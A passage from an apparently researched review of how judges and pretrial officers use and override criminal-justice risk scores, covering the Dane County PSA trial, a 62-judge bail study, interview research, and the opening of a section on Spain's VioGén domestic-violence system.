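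Judges on these calls did not see the defendant, but a name could suggest the defendant's race, and the forms available to judges at the time recorded it. Officers also read out a description of the incident from the police report. Researchers working from court data cannot see that description, so some of the difference may come from details that differed between the two groups. Even so, the default was supposed to make bail more consistent, and letting judges override it with a couple of words left room for bail to become less consistent.

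### Recommendations in other settings

Older evidence from sentencing also suggests that recommendations can influence judges even when they are wrong. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which officials made arithmetic mistakes when calculating the sentence recommended by guidelines. The actual sentence tended to move in the direction of the mistake. Judges had the same kind of facts before them as in correctly calculated cases, so the difference came from the recommendation.

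US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people facing deportation, made the opposite change to Kentucky's when it stopped its risk tool from recommending release. In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2024), which Albright discusses, David Hausman found that release rates then fell by 50%. One would expect a fall of this size and direction if officers had been relying on the recommendation to protect themselves from blame.

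The cause is less clear than in Kentucky, because ICE changed the tool's predictions and its recommendations at the same time. Officers may have released fewer people because the tool no longer recommended release, or because it now rated more people as dangerous or likely to abscond. ICE officers also work for the agency that sets the recommendations, so they may have taken the removal of the release recommendation as an instruction to detain more people. Kentucky's judges did not work for the legislature and could ignore its advice with little consequence, which makes the effect there more surprising.

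## Dane County: a randomised trial of showing judges the score

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial, whereas researchers in Kentucky and Virginia had to estimate a score's influence from cutoffs and from what happened after the law changed. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the judge at a first bail hearing in Dane County saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about half of cases, chosen in effect at random. Seeing the PSA moved the judge's decisions modestly towards its recommendations but had no measurable effect on missed court dates, new arrests or days in jail.

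### The Public Safety Assessment

Arnold Ventures, a foundation, paid for the PSA's development, and more than 40 US jurisdictions have adopted it, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. Court staff can complete it from records, without interviewing the defendant. It uses nine facts, none of them race or gender, to produce three scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2025), a talk on the trial, lists the points. The table has eight rows because earlier misdemeanour and felony convictions, which count as separate facts, share a row.

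| Recorded fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier conviction | 1 | 1, or 2 if both misdemeanour and felony | 1 |
| Earlier violent conviction | – | 1, or 2 if three or more | 1, or 2 if three or more |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
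| Missed a court date in the past two years | 2, or 4 if two or more | 1, or 2 if two or more | – |
| Missed a court date before that | 1 | – | – |
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The point totals for missing court and for a new arrest are each converted to a score from 1 to 6. The total for violence produces a warning flag if it reaches 4. Peter, the invented shoplifter with a pending charge, one recent missed court date and one old conviction, has 4 points for the risk of missing court and 5 for the risk of a new arrest. Both totals convert to a score of 4. He has only 2 points for violence, so he gets no flag.

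A second formula, which each county writes for itself, turns the scores into a recommendation about bail and supervision. Judges in Dane County may ignore the recommendation.

### How the trial worked

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes the hearings. A court commissioner, a kind of judge, handled 20 to 40 people in an afternoon and spent three to seven minutes on each. A prosecutor and a public defender spoke, and the commissioner then chose between a signature bond, which requires no money in advance, and cash bail. Wisconsin law also allows detention without bail, but officials found the procedure too burdensome to use. A commissioner who wanted to keep someone in jail therefore set a high cash bail.

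A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, the commissioner and both lawyers received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. In odd-numbered cases, the software blocked the printout. Everyone in the courtroom could see the number, so mistakes were easy to catch. The two groups were alike in age, race, gender, charges and scores.

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the vast majority of the hearings. He told the researchers that the PSA was "the best tool I have" and that he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on outcomes.

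Most published analyses use only the first year of cases. Greiner and colleagues examined 2,262 of them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses only each person's first case, which leaves 1,891. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly updated version of the same data, which covers about 40% of the cases in the trial. A final report on the full trial came out in 2024.

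### How far the judge moved

Imai's counts show how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation in each group.

| | PSA not shown (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge more lenient than the tool | 195 | 162 |
| Judge harsher than the tool | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

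Most of the agreement between judges' decisions and the PSA was present even when judges did not see the score. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the true effect is probably between 2 and 10 points.

The judge overrode the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases in which it was shown. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that the judge went against it in slightly more than 30% of cases, but that figure comes from cases in which the judge had not seen the recommendation, so those decisions were not overrides. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review mistakenly reports that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70% of the time.

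The judge granted 705 signature bonds in each group. As in Virginia, the score changed who received leniency but not how many people did. The first-year figures from Greiner and colleagues show the pattern by score.

| Score for a new arrest | Signature bonds, PSA not shown | Signature bonds, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 64.7% |
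| 5 | 55.8% | 45.5% |
| 6 | 41.3% | 25.0% |

The effect on a few people was much larger than the average. Among those with the highest score for missing court, the share given signature bonds fell from 35.6% to 17.1%. For someone like Peter, who scored 4 for a new arrest, the chance of a signature bond fell by about 7 percentage points.

Imai and colleagues also found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. The share of women given signature bonds rose from 79% to 84%, but with only 400 women in the data, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

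The trial can't show which part of the printout influenced the judge. Hanson said he looked first at the score for missing court and at recent missed dates, then checked whether the person had a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he doubted it was based on evidence. Some of the PSA's apparent influence may come from the summary of the person's record, which a county could print without any score. Hanson also said he paid little attention to the violence flag, but the share of signature bonds among people with the flag fell from 57% to 43% when the printout was available. He may have been reacting to the long records that people with the flag often have.

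The recommendation probably matters most when the other considerations are balanced. PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing before another commissioner where the defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. The commissioner called it "a close call" and granted a signature bond to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

### How to compare errors that nobody can see

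To find out whether these changes improved the decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at false negatives (signature bonds followed by a new arrest) and false positives (cash bail for people who would not have been arrested again if given a signature bond). The court's records show only the false negatives, because of the selective labels problem.

The rate of new arrests was 23% among people given cash bail and 29% among people given signature bonds. Some of those given cash bail spent the period in jail, where they had little chance to offend, so their lower rate doesn't show that the judge set bail for the safer people.

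The solution is to measure the difference in false positives between the two groups without knowing the number in either. Let *b* be the share of people who would stay out of trouble if they received a signature bond. Each of them receives either cash bail, which is a false positive (FP), or a signature bond, which is a true negative (TN). So:

PSA shown: FP₁ + TN₁ = b

PSA not shown: FP₀ + TN₀ = b

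Subtracting: FP₁ − FP₀ = −(TN₁ − TN₀)

Nobody knows *b*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels when the groups are compared. The records show the true negatives, who are the people given signature bonds and not arrested again. If one group has 4 more true negatives per 100 cases than the other, it must have 4 fewer false positives per 100.

Here is an invented example with 100 cases in each group. The last two rows try out different values of *b*.

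| | PSA not shown | PSA shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest (false negatives) | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest (true negatives) | 50 | 54 | +4 |
| False positives if *b* is 60 | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| False positives if *b* is 75 | 25 | 21 | −4 |

The guess changes the number of false positives but not the difference. In this example, a judge who sees the PSA makes 2 fewer false negatives and 4 fewer false positives per 100 cases, or 6 fewer errors in total. Someone who thinks unnecessary bail is half as bad as a new arrest can count the improvement as 2 + (½ × 4) = 4.

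The method allows the judge to decide non-randomly and to use unrecorded facts, but it assumes that the printout affects people's behaviour only through the bail decision. Two features of the trial may violate that assumption. The commissioner usually mentioned the PSA aloud, so defendants could hear about it. And when the commissioner ordered supervision without setting its level, the county's pretrial office followed the PSA's recommended level in even-numbered cases and used its own judgment in odd-numbered ones. Two people with the same bail decision could therefore face different supervision. If that affected their behaviour, *b* would differ between the groups and would not cancel exactly. The effect is probably small, given how similar the outcomes were.

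### Did the judge make fewer errors?

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of error, overall or for men, women, white or non-white defendants. Imai's counts allow a rough version of the calculation, without the researchers' statistical adjustments.

| Share of all cases | PSA not shown | PSA shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
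| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |

False positives therefore fell by 0.7 points and total errors by about 1.7. The same calculation for missed court dates gives a rise of 0.8 points. Either change could be due to chance, because the margin of error is about 7 points in each direction.

If the PSA only ever moved the judge towards its recommendation, it changed about 6 decisions in 100. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, errors would have fallen by only about 6 percentage points. A realistic tool corrects some mistakes and introduces others, so the gain would be perhaps 1 or 2 points, which this sample was too small to detect. The adjusted estimates are probably more precise than the rough ones, but not by enough to detect a gain that small. The trial is good evidence that the PSA did not greatly change the judge's accuracy, but it cannot rule out a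 small effect.

Hanson's confidence that the tool improved his decisions doesn't settle the question either, because he, like the sentencing judge in *Loomis*, could not know what he would have decided without it.

### Would the tool have done better alone?

No group in the trial had its bail set by the tool alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had.

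The key cases are those in which the judge and the tool disagreed. In the 943 cases without a printout, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the tool would have set cash bail, and the records show how those people behaved. The judge also set cash bail for 89 people to whom the tool would have given signature bonds, so we can't know what they would have done with one. The assumption most favourable to the tool on false positives is that all 89 would have stayed out of trouble. Even then, the tool would have produced more false positives than the judge if more than 89 of the 195 (46%) stayed out of trouble. Of all the people given signature bonds in the 943 cases, 70% did.

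The full analysis confirms that the tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail, but it is not clear whether the tool would have had more or fewer false negatives (signature bonds followed by a new arrest). It is therefore too simple to call the tool's decisions "less accurate", as the paper's heading does. For all defendants together, the judge was clearly better only if one unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as one false negative. With equal weights, the overall comparison is inconclusive, although the tool made significantly more total errors for non-white defendants. The tool was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

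The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. Local officials had chosen the cutoffs, and a more lenient formula using the same scores would have produced fewer false positives, so the result does not show that the scores themselves are at fault.

The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open-source language model, to decide each case. It too was harsher than the judge and would have set unnecessary bail more often. The model was at a disadvantage because it received only the facts behind the PSA, not the police affidavit or the lawyers' arguments. It was also told to set cash bail if the risks were "too high", but not how high that was. Llama 3 is much weaker than current models, so the result is weak evidence of what they could do.

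Finally, the team looked for the cases in which showing judges the PSA would help most. The best rule was to show it only for people with a violence flag and relatively high scores on the other two scales. This would have reduced the error rate by 1 percentage point, which the researchers call a small gain.

### Why outcomes did not change

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results from all 30 months of the trial, with a two-year follow-up. The full results still showed a modest shift in decisions. Among people who scored 5 for risk of a new arrest, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of people in the PSA group had a new arrest before their case ended, against 27% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail and measures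 of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail itself had little effect on what defendants did. They estimate that the type of bail would change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, who would offend or miss court under a signature bond but not under, say, a low cash bail. This estimate rests on stronger assumptions than the comparison of errors, because it requires knowing how the same person would behave under two different decisions.

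If the second explanation is right, even a perfect score could not have prevented many arrests by improving bail decisions, though it could still have kept people out of jail by sparing them unnecessary bail. The number of days in jail was unchanged, perhaps simply because the judge granted as many signature bonds without the PSA as with it.

Before these results were available, Clark-Bernhardt's memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019) announced that county staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant from 3 January 2020. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports that the study found neither the hoped-for improvements nor any harm, and says that the county uses the PSA.

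### One judge in one county

The margins of error describe only how the results might vary with a different set of cases. Hanson made nearly all these decisions, so even thousands more of his cases would not show how the results might vary with a different judge. Virginia's judges differed enormously in how often they followed their tool. The effect might have been much larger in a county whose commissioner trusted the recommendation more than Hanson did.

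Hanson may also have learned from the printouts how the PSA scores people. He said that, with experience, he became better at guessing the scores he was not shown. If those guesses affected his decisions, the PSA also influenced the group without it, and the trial understates the effect of introducing the tool. Using only each person's first case reduces the risk that he remembered their scores from an earlier hearing, but he could still have learned the tool's general logic.

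Cash bail is also an imperfect measure of detention. Some people pay it and go home, while some with signature bonds stay in jail because of an immigration hold or another case. The main analysis uses new arrests to measure errors, although under Wisconsin law the amount of bail is meant to ensure that the person returns to court. The results for missed court dates were similar, so this problem probably matters less.

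### Other field studies

Older field studies are more favourable to risk tools but less reliable. A 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, combined 22 observational studies and found odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. If 40% of defendants were jailed without the tools, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean about 30% were jailed with them, and if 30% reoffended without the tools, 0.85 would mean about 27% did with them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reductions small, but a 10-point fall in incarceration would be substantial if the tools had caused it.

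The meta-analysis gives little reason to believe that they did. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Dane County shows how such studies can mislead. In the year before it introduced the PSA, the county cut the median wait for a first hearing from about 65 hours to 48. Around the same time, it began sending text reminders of court dates and stopped requiring drug tests for every released defendant. In a simple before-and-after study, the effects of all these changes could have been mistaken for effects of the PSA.

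MDRC's study of Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, has a similar problem. It found that the county released more defendants after adopting the PSA, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county also changed other policies, and it had already been using a different risk tool. The results suggest that a county can release more people without obvious harm to public safety, but they don't show that the score made this possible.

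### Do judges over-rely on scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have modest effects, and they find no sign of over-reliance. They acknowledge that the good studies supporting these conclusions cover only a few tools in a few, mostly American, settings. The first conclusion is reasonable as a description of average effects, but Kentucky's 15-point rise in release without money bail is a large exception, and the effect on Dane County's highest scorers was not modest either.

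The second conclusion is weaker, because a judge could rely too heavily on the score in particular cases even if its average effect is small. To detect this, researchers need to know which scores were wrong or which files contained a good reason to depart from them. The computer fault in Allegheny County allowed such a test for child welfare staff. The Dane County trial did not identify mistaken scores, so it can't show whether the judge would have noticed one. Ben-Michael and colleagues did test whether seeing the PSA made the judge better at choosing when to depart from it, and found no significant improvement.

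The tool changed about 6 decisions in 100, so over-reliance on it can't have made many decisions worse in Dane County, unless it also pushed the judge away from its advice in other cases. But two lawyers were present at these hearings, and the commissioner was sceptical of the recommendation. A hurried judge on the telephone, with no lawyer to object, might respond differently, and so might a judge whom the law requires to justify every departure from the recommendation.

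Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point to Virginia, where the score's influence faded, as a reason not to fear automation bias. That is reassuring if judges stopped following bad advice, but they may equally have ignored the tool altogether, including when it was right. More trials with more judges would help. By 2020 the Dane County researchers had started three in another state. These randomised defendants rather than hearings, so that a judge would not see a defendant's scores at one hearing and have to decide without them at the next.

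## Bail overrides: who departs from the tool, why, and with what results

The most common safeguard on a risk score is to have a human make the final decision. The main argument for this is that a judge can spot cases the tool gets wrong. The Dane County trial could not test this well because one commissioner made nearly all the decisions. A study of 62 bail judges in another US city tested it better and found that most of them predicted misconduct less accurately than the tool they were overriding, though a few predicted it more accurately.

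### A city with 62 bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases.

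Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. Because the tool usually recommended release, overrides toward detention (about 10 in every 100 cases) were slightly more common than overrides toward release (about 8). The recommendation still had some influence, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where it changed from release to detention.

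The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. Besides the scores, the report contained facts the tool did not use, including the defendant's address and telephone number, the details of the charge, and any aggravating circumstances a pretrial officer had noted, such as a threat to a victim. The researchers obtained these reports, so they could see most of what the judges saw. The law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before the case ended, so accuracy in predicting those outcomes is a fair standard here.

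### How to compare a judge with the tool

A judge may override a recommendation simply because she is more lenient than the people who chose the cutoff. To separate leniency from predictive skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. Suppose 13 of her 80 missed court or were arrested, and only 10 of the tool's 80 would have done so. Her departures from the tool's ranking then led to three extra cases of misconduct. If she had followed that ranking, the two groups would be identical and the difference zero, however lenient she was.

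The selective labels problem arises again because the judge detained some of the tool's 80. To estimate how those people would have behaved if released, the researchers used the court's rota, which in effect assigned cases at random among the judges on each shift, so those judges received similar defendants. The table uses invented figures to show what three judges did with defendants whose scores would put them among the tool's 80.

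| Judge | Share of these defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10.5% |
| B | 90% | 11.5% |
| C | 95% | 12.0% |
| Nobody (estimate) | 100% | 12.5% |

Misconduct rises by 1 percentage point for every 10-point increase in the release rate. Extending that trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimated misconduct rate of 12.5%, or 10 of the 80, for the whole group, including the people whom some judges detained. The researchers repeated this for a range of cutoffs so that they had a comparison for every judge's release rate.

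The method assumes that the line continues in the same direction. The extension is usually short because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. As a check, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. Without random assignment, best-case and worst-case assumptions alone would have put that share anywhere from 0% to 98%.

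### Nine in ten did worse

In the published study (2025), Angelova and colleagues report that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it and 10% did better. Most judges' overrides were no better than random. In the working paper, 69% of judges did worse than random, but the margin of error is about plus or minus 28 points, compared with about 12 for the 90% figure. The evidence is therefore strong that most judges did worse than the tool, but much weaker that most did worse than random.

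On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool, so the result was not due to judges caring more about serious crimes than about missed court dates. About a third of judges treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike than the tool would have. The more accurate judges tended to be fairer, which suggests that the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

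The 90% figure is a share of judges, not of overrides. A judge who did worse than the tool overall may still have made many good overrides, along with a larger number of bad ones. The study also compares judges who have the tool with the tool alone, so it doesn't show whether having the tool improved or worsened the judges' decisions.

Angelova and colleagues calculate that releasing every defendant would have produced a lower misconduct rate (14.7%) than the judges achieved among the people they released (15.9%), although the total number of cases would have risen slightly. Of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, and about 13 of those missed court or were arrested. Releasing all 100 would have led to about 15 such cases, so the city could have freed 17 more people with one or two more cases of misconduct. Taken literally, the figures imply that the people the judges jailed were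 lower risk than the people they released. The margin of error also allows for the two groups being about equally risky, but even that would be a poor result for judges whose task was to tell them apart.

This comparison removes any difference in strictness and tests only who ranks defendants better. The Dane County trial seems to conflict with its result, since the tool alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioner did, but the trial's comparison counted the harshness of the county's formula against the tool.

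### What the better judges did differently

The researchers split the judges into two groups to study their behaviour. The "high-skill" group contains every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the tool was below 90%, so it is larger than the best tenth of judges and probably includes some who did worse than the tool.

The two groups overrode the tool equally often, at the same scores, and for people who were similar on the facts the tool uses. They differed in how they treated the other facts in the report.

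| Fact in the report | Weaker judges, compared with better ones | Did it predict misconduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-state address | Less likely to release | Not much |
| No telephone number | Less likely to release | Not much |
| Aggravating circumstance noted by an officer | More likely to release | Yes |
| Charge of violence against an adult | More likely to release | Yes |

These habits explain only a small part of the gap. Misconduct among people released by the weaker judges was 3.5 points higher than it would have been under the tool. The way these judges typically used the tool's own facts accounted for 0.7 points of the difference, or 1.0 points when the other facts in the report were included. The estimates are rough, but most of the gap seems to come from inconsistency or from things the report did not record. Teaching judges to ignore out-of-state addresses would therefore help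 only a little.

The researchers traced some of the inconsistency to upsetting cases. Occasionally a judge handled the case of someone who had been released before trial, usually by a different judge, and then arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, the release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points among the weaker judges and hardly changed among the better ones, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Among all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants, then recovered within a few shifts. A careful reassessment of risk would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

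Better judges also set different conditions of release. They required money about 10 points less often, and ordered supervision 13 points more often and drug and alcohol conditions 9 points more often. If supervision or treatment prevented misconduct, these judges would have had lower misconduct rates without being better at predicting it.

It would be hard to pick out the better judges in advance, because experience, politics and legal training did not distinguish them. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested eight traits, so one result of that strength could easily be due to chance. However, judges who did worse than the tool in the first half of their cases tended to do so in the second half too.

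### Why judges say they override

Interviews can reveal reasons that court records leave out, but they can't show whether those reasons were sound. For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three places that used the PSA, the tool tested in Dane County. All the judges saw some value in it, but they called it "one tool among many". Even those who liked it most tended to think it confirmed decisions they had already reached and would be more useful to less experienced colleagues.

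These judges said they might override the tool if a defendant had a mental illness or faced a weapons charge, or if a victim of domestic violence was afraid. One was inclined to override it in the other direction, toward release, for people who repeatedly miss court over minor nuisance charges. The tool scored them as very high risk, but she thought jailing them was counterproductive. Another judge guessed that judges are right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together 80%. The 80% seems optimistic, since most of the 62 judges did worse with the tool than it would have done alone.

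Fear of criticism also shapes overrides. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large criminal courts and watched hearings in one of them. Judges said their worst fear was releasing someone who then hurt somebody and seeing it on the news. They faced no similar consequence for detaining a person with a low score. This supports Albright's explanation for Kentucky, where a recommendation to release someone seemed to protect judges from blame.

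Judges in Esthappan's study cited the score when it helped them defend a decision. One admitted using it to justify a release that a victim opposed. When the score did not help, judges routinely said they were deciding despite it and added a brief moral judgment about the case. A judge who cites a score might therefore have decided the same way without it, as the sentencing judge in *Loomis* said he would have. But the score can also be the main basis for a decision. Another judge described arriving in court unprepared, opening the file and going straight to the number.

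Some judges appear to override a tool when they have not consulted it. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania, 15 of them judges, about a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. For people at low or high risk, the tool prints "Additional Information" on a form to suggest that the judge order a background report, but it does not show the judge a score. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the tool's output, and neither could remember it changing a decision. One judge did not believe the tool was in use in the county and telephoned a supervisor during the interview to check.

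Most of these judges ignored the tool's suggestions rather than weighing and rejecting them, so comparing the suggestions with the judges' orders would show many departures that were not considered disagreements. The judges had settled habits about when to order a report, and in many counties the reports contained little that they could not learn by asking the defendant. Ordering one could also keep someone in jail for another two months. Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason. Several judges who ignored this tool wanted more data at sentencing, and some were enthusiastic about a different risk tool. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had removed the most informative parts of the tool they ignored, including the score itself. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, but they were probably more interested in risk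 tools than their colleagues, so the sample is unlikely to exaggerate how many judges ignored this one.

### Overrides before the judge sees the case

A pretrial officer often calculates the score and writes the report, and can change either before the judge reads it. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in bail decisions, most of them in Virginia, which has a bail tool separate from its sentencing scores. One Virginia officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30. Another officer described changing the answers about work and drug use when a defendant was close to a cutoff, to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes keeping the new answers.

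Officers in Virginia may override the recommendation if they give the court a short written explanation, but state guidelines limit overrides to 15% of recommendations. Some officers avoid the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances alongside it. The limit therefore reduces official overrides but not necessarily the officers' influence.

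Officers' reasons for departing from the tool resemble the judges'. One officer opposed releasing anyone charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, for fear of being blamed if the person offended again. The officer said, "let the judge override me". But the judge may also be relying on the officer's recommendation for protection from blame. Another officer recommended jail for homeless people who used heroin every day, because she feared they would die if released.

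Such changes distort the statistics. If an officer alters an answer and the judge follows the resulting recommendation, the court records the decision as agreement with the tool, although the judge really agreed with the officer. Officers may also have prompted some of the overrides attributed to the 62 judges. In that city, officers recommended departing from the tool in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention, and judges' harsh overrides were more common in those cases. Riley's interviews show how these practices work but not how often they occur.

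### Four kinds of override

People override the tool for four kinds of reasons, and accuracy studies are a better test of some than of others. Peter in the table is the invented shoplifter who missed a court date.

| Kind of override | Example | What a study of accuracy can show |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a factual error | The missed court date belongs to another man with Peter's name, so the judge disregards it | Whether such corrections improve decisions, if researchers can establish the true facts |
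| Adding missing information | Peter has a letter proving that he was in hospital on the day | Whether judges who use such information predict better than the tool |
| Pursuing another aim | A judge gives a 19-year-old probation despite a high score, because she blames him less | How many offences follow, but not whether mercy was worth the risk |
| Acting on bias or an irrelevant cue | A judge jails a man because he lives in another state | Whether the cue predicts misconduct, but not whether using it is fair |

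Researchers can rarely study the first kind separately, because they seldom know which scores are wrong. Allegheny County was an exception, and child welfare staff there were less likely to act on a mistaken flag than on a correct one. The study of 62 judges measures the combined result of all four kinds. Its findings suggest that, for most of the judges, overrides based on poor cues or inconsistent judgment outweighed any that corrected an error or added useful information.

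In that study, an override made out of mercy counts as a mistake if the person is later arrested. This is reasonable there because the city's law allowed judges to consider only risk. It would not be reasonable in Virginia's sentencing courts, where leniency towards the young has a recognised legal basis, and Angelova and colleagues warn that their method is hard to apply to sentencing for this reason. Aims other than risk can also be harsh. The officer who wanted to keep heroin users in jail had an aim that the score does not measure, and the defendants would have lost their liberty as a result.

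The kinds of override can be hard to tell apart in practice. Esthappan watched a judge detain a man with a low score because he had used a gun with an extended magazine, which holds more ammunition than usual. If such weapons predict violence before trial, the judge added information that the tool lacked. Otherwise, she reacted to an alarming detail, or perhaps punished him before he had been convicted. The same judge dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. She may have been right both times, but nobody can tell from her explanations alone.

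### Would recorded reasons or feedback help?

A judge's written reason for departing from the tool is useful only if it is specific enough to check. In Kentucky, "flight risk" was accepted as a reason, and "despite the score" explains even less. If judges had to name the fact that led them to depart, researchers could test whether that fact predicted misconduct. This would work well for facts that judges sincerely consider relevant, such as an out-of-state address, but badly for racial bias, which judges are unlikely to write down and may not recognise in themselves.

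If most judges elsewhere do as badly as those in the 62-judge study, a duty to give reasons could reduce pretrial misconduct by discouraging overrides, even if the remaining overrides were no better. But it would also discourage the better judges from overriding, unless they found it easier to explain their decisions. Another risk, seen among Virginia's pretrial officers, is that people who want to avoid a rule about formal overrides may get the result they want in a less visible way.

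Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who got into trouble, so that the judges learn which facts matter. DeMichele and colleagues also recommend that researchers report results back to judges. Neither team tested its proposal. Experience alone does not seem to be enough, because judges with more years on the bench were no better at overriding the tool.

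The effect of feedback would depend heavily on its form. A judge who hears only about the people who offended gets a one-sided picture, and the weaker judges already seemed to overreact to such news. In Green and Chen's laboratory experiment, learning the outcome after every case made people less accurate. A summary of hundreds of cases, including the people who came back to court without trouble, would be less misleading, but a judge still could not learn from it directly which of the people she detained would have behaved well.

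Grading individual judges would be harder. Even with about 600 cases per judge over nearly three and a half years, the study's estimates were too imprecise to identify reliably which judges did better than the tool. A court that wanted to give its best judges more freedom and its worst judges less would often choose the wrong ones. It could more easily pool all its judges' cases and tell the judges which facts had predicted misconduct.

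The court could also add those facts to the tool, as Angelova and colleagues propose, so that judges could consider them without overriding it. But some of the useful facts are pretrial officers' own assessments, such as whether a defendant threatens a victim. If these assessments added to a defendant's score, an officer who feared blame could raise the score by recording a threat, and the judge would see only the higher number.

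## Spain: a domestic violence score that police rarely change

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a male partner or former partner, a police officer enters the facts into a system called VioGén, which rates her risk of another attack. The rating determines how much protection she gets. Officers seem to change it in about one case in twenty, whereas the 62 US bail judges overrode their tool in nearly one in five. The low Spanish rate can't show how far the rating alters what officers do, though critics often cite it as proof that an algorithm makes the decision.

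Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007, following a 2004 law on violence against women. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. By January 2025, police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the ministerial order with the current rules.

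### From the interview to a risk level

The form that police used before the 2025 reform had 35 risk indicators. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), the ministry's manual for officers, sorts them into five groups.

| Group | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violence in the relationship | 6 | Weapons, threats, attacks getting worse in the past six months |
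| The man she has reported | 17 | Extreme jealousy, harassment, breaches of court orders, suicidal thoughts |
| The woman's vulnerability | 5 | Serious illness, no support from family or friends |
| Children | 3 | Violence or threats against them |
| Aggravating circumstances | 4 | She recently told him she wanted to leave, or she thinks he could kill her |

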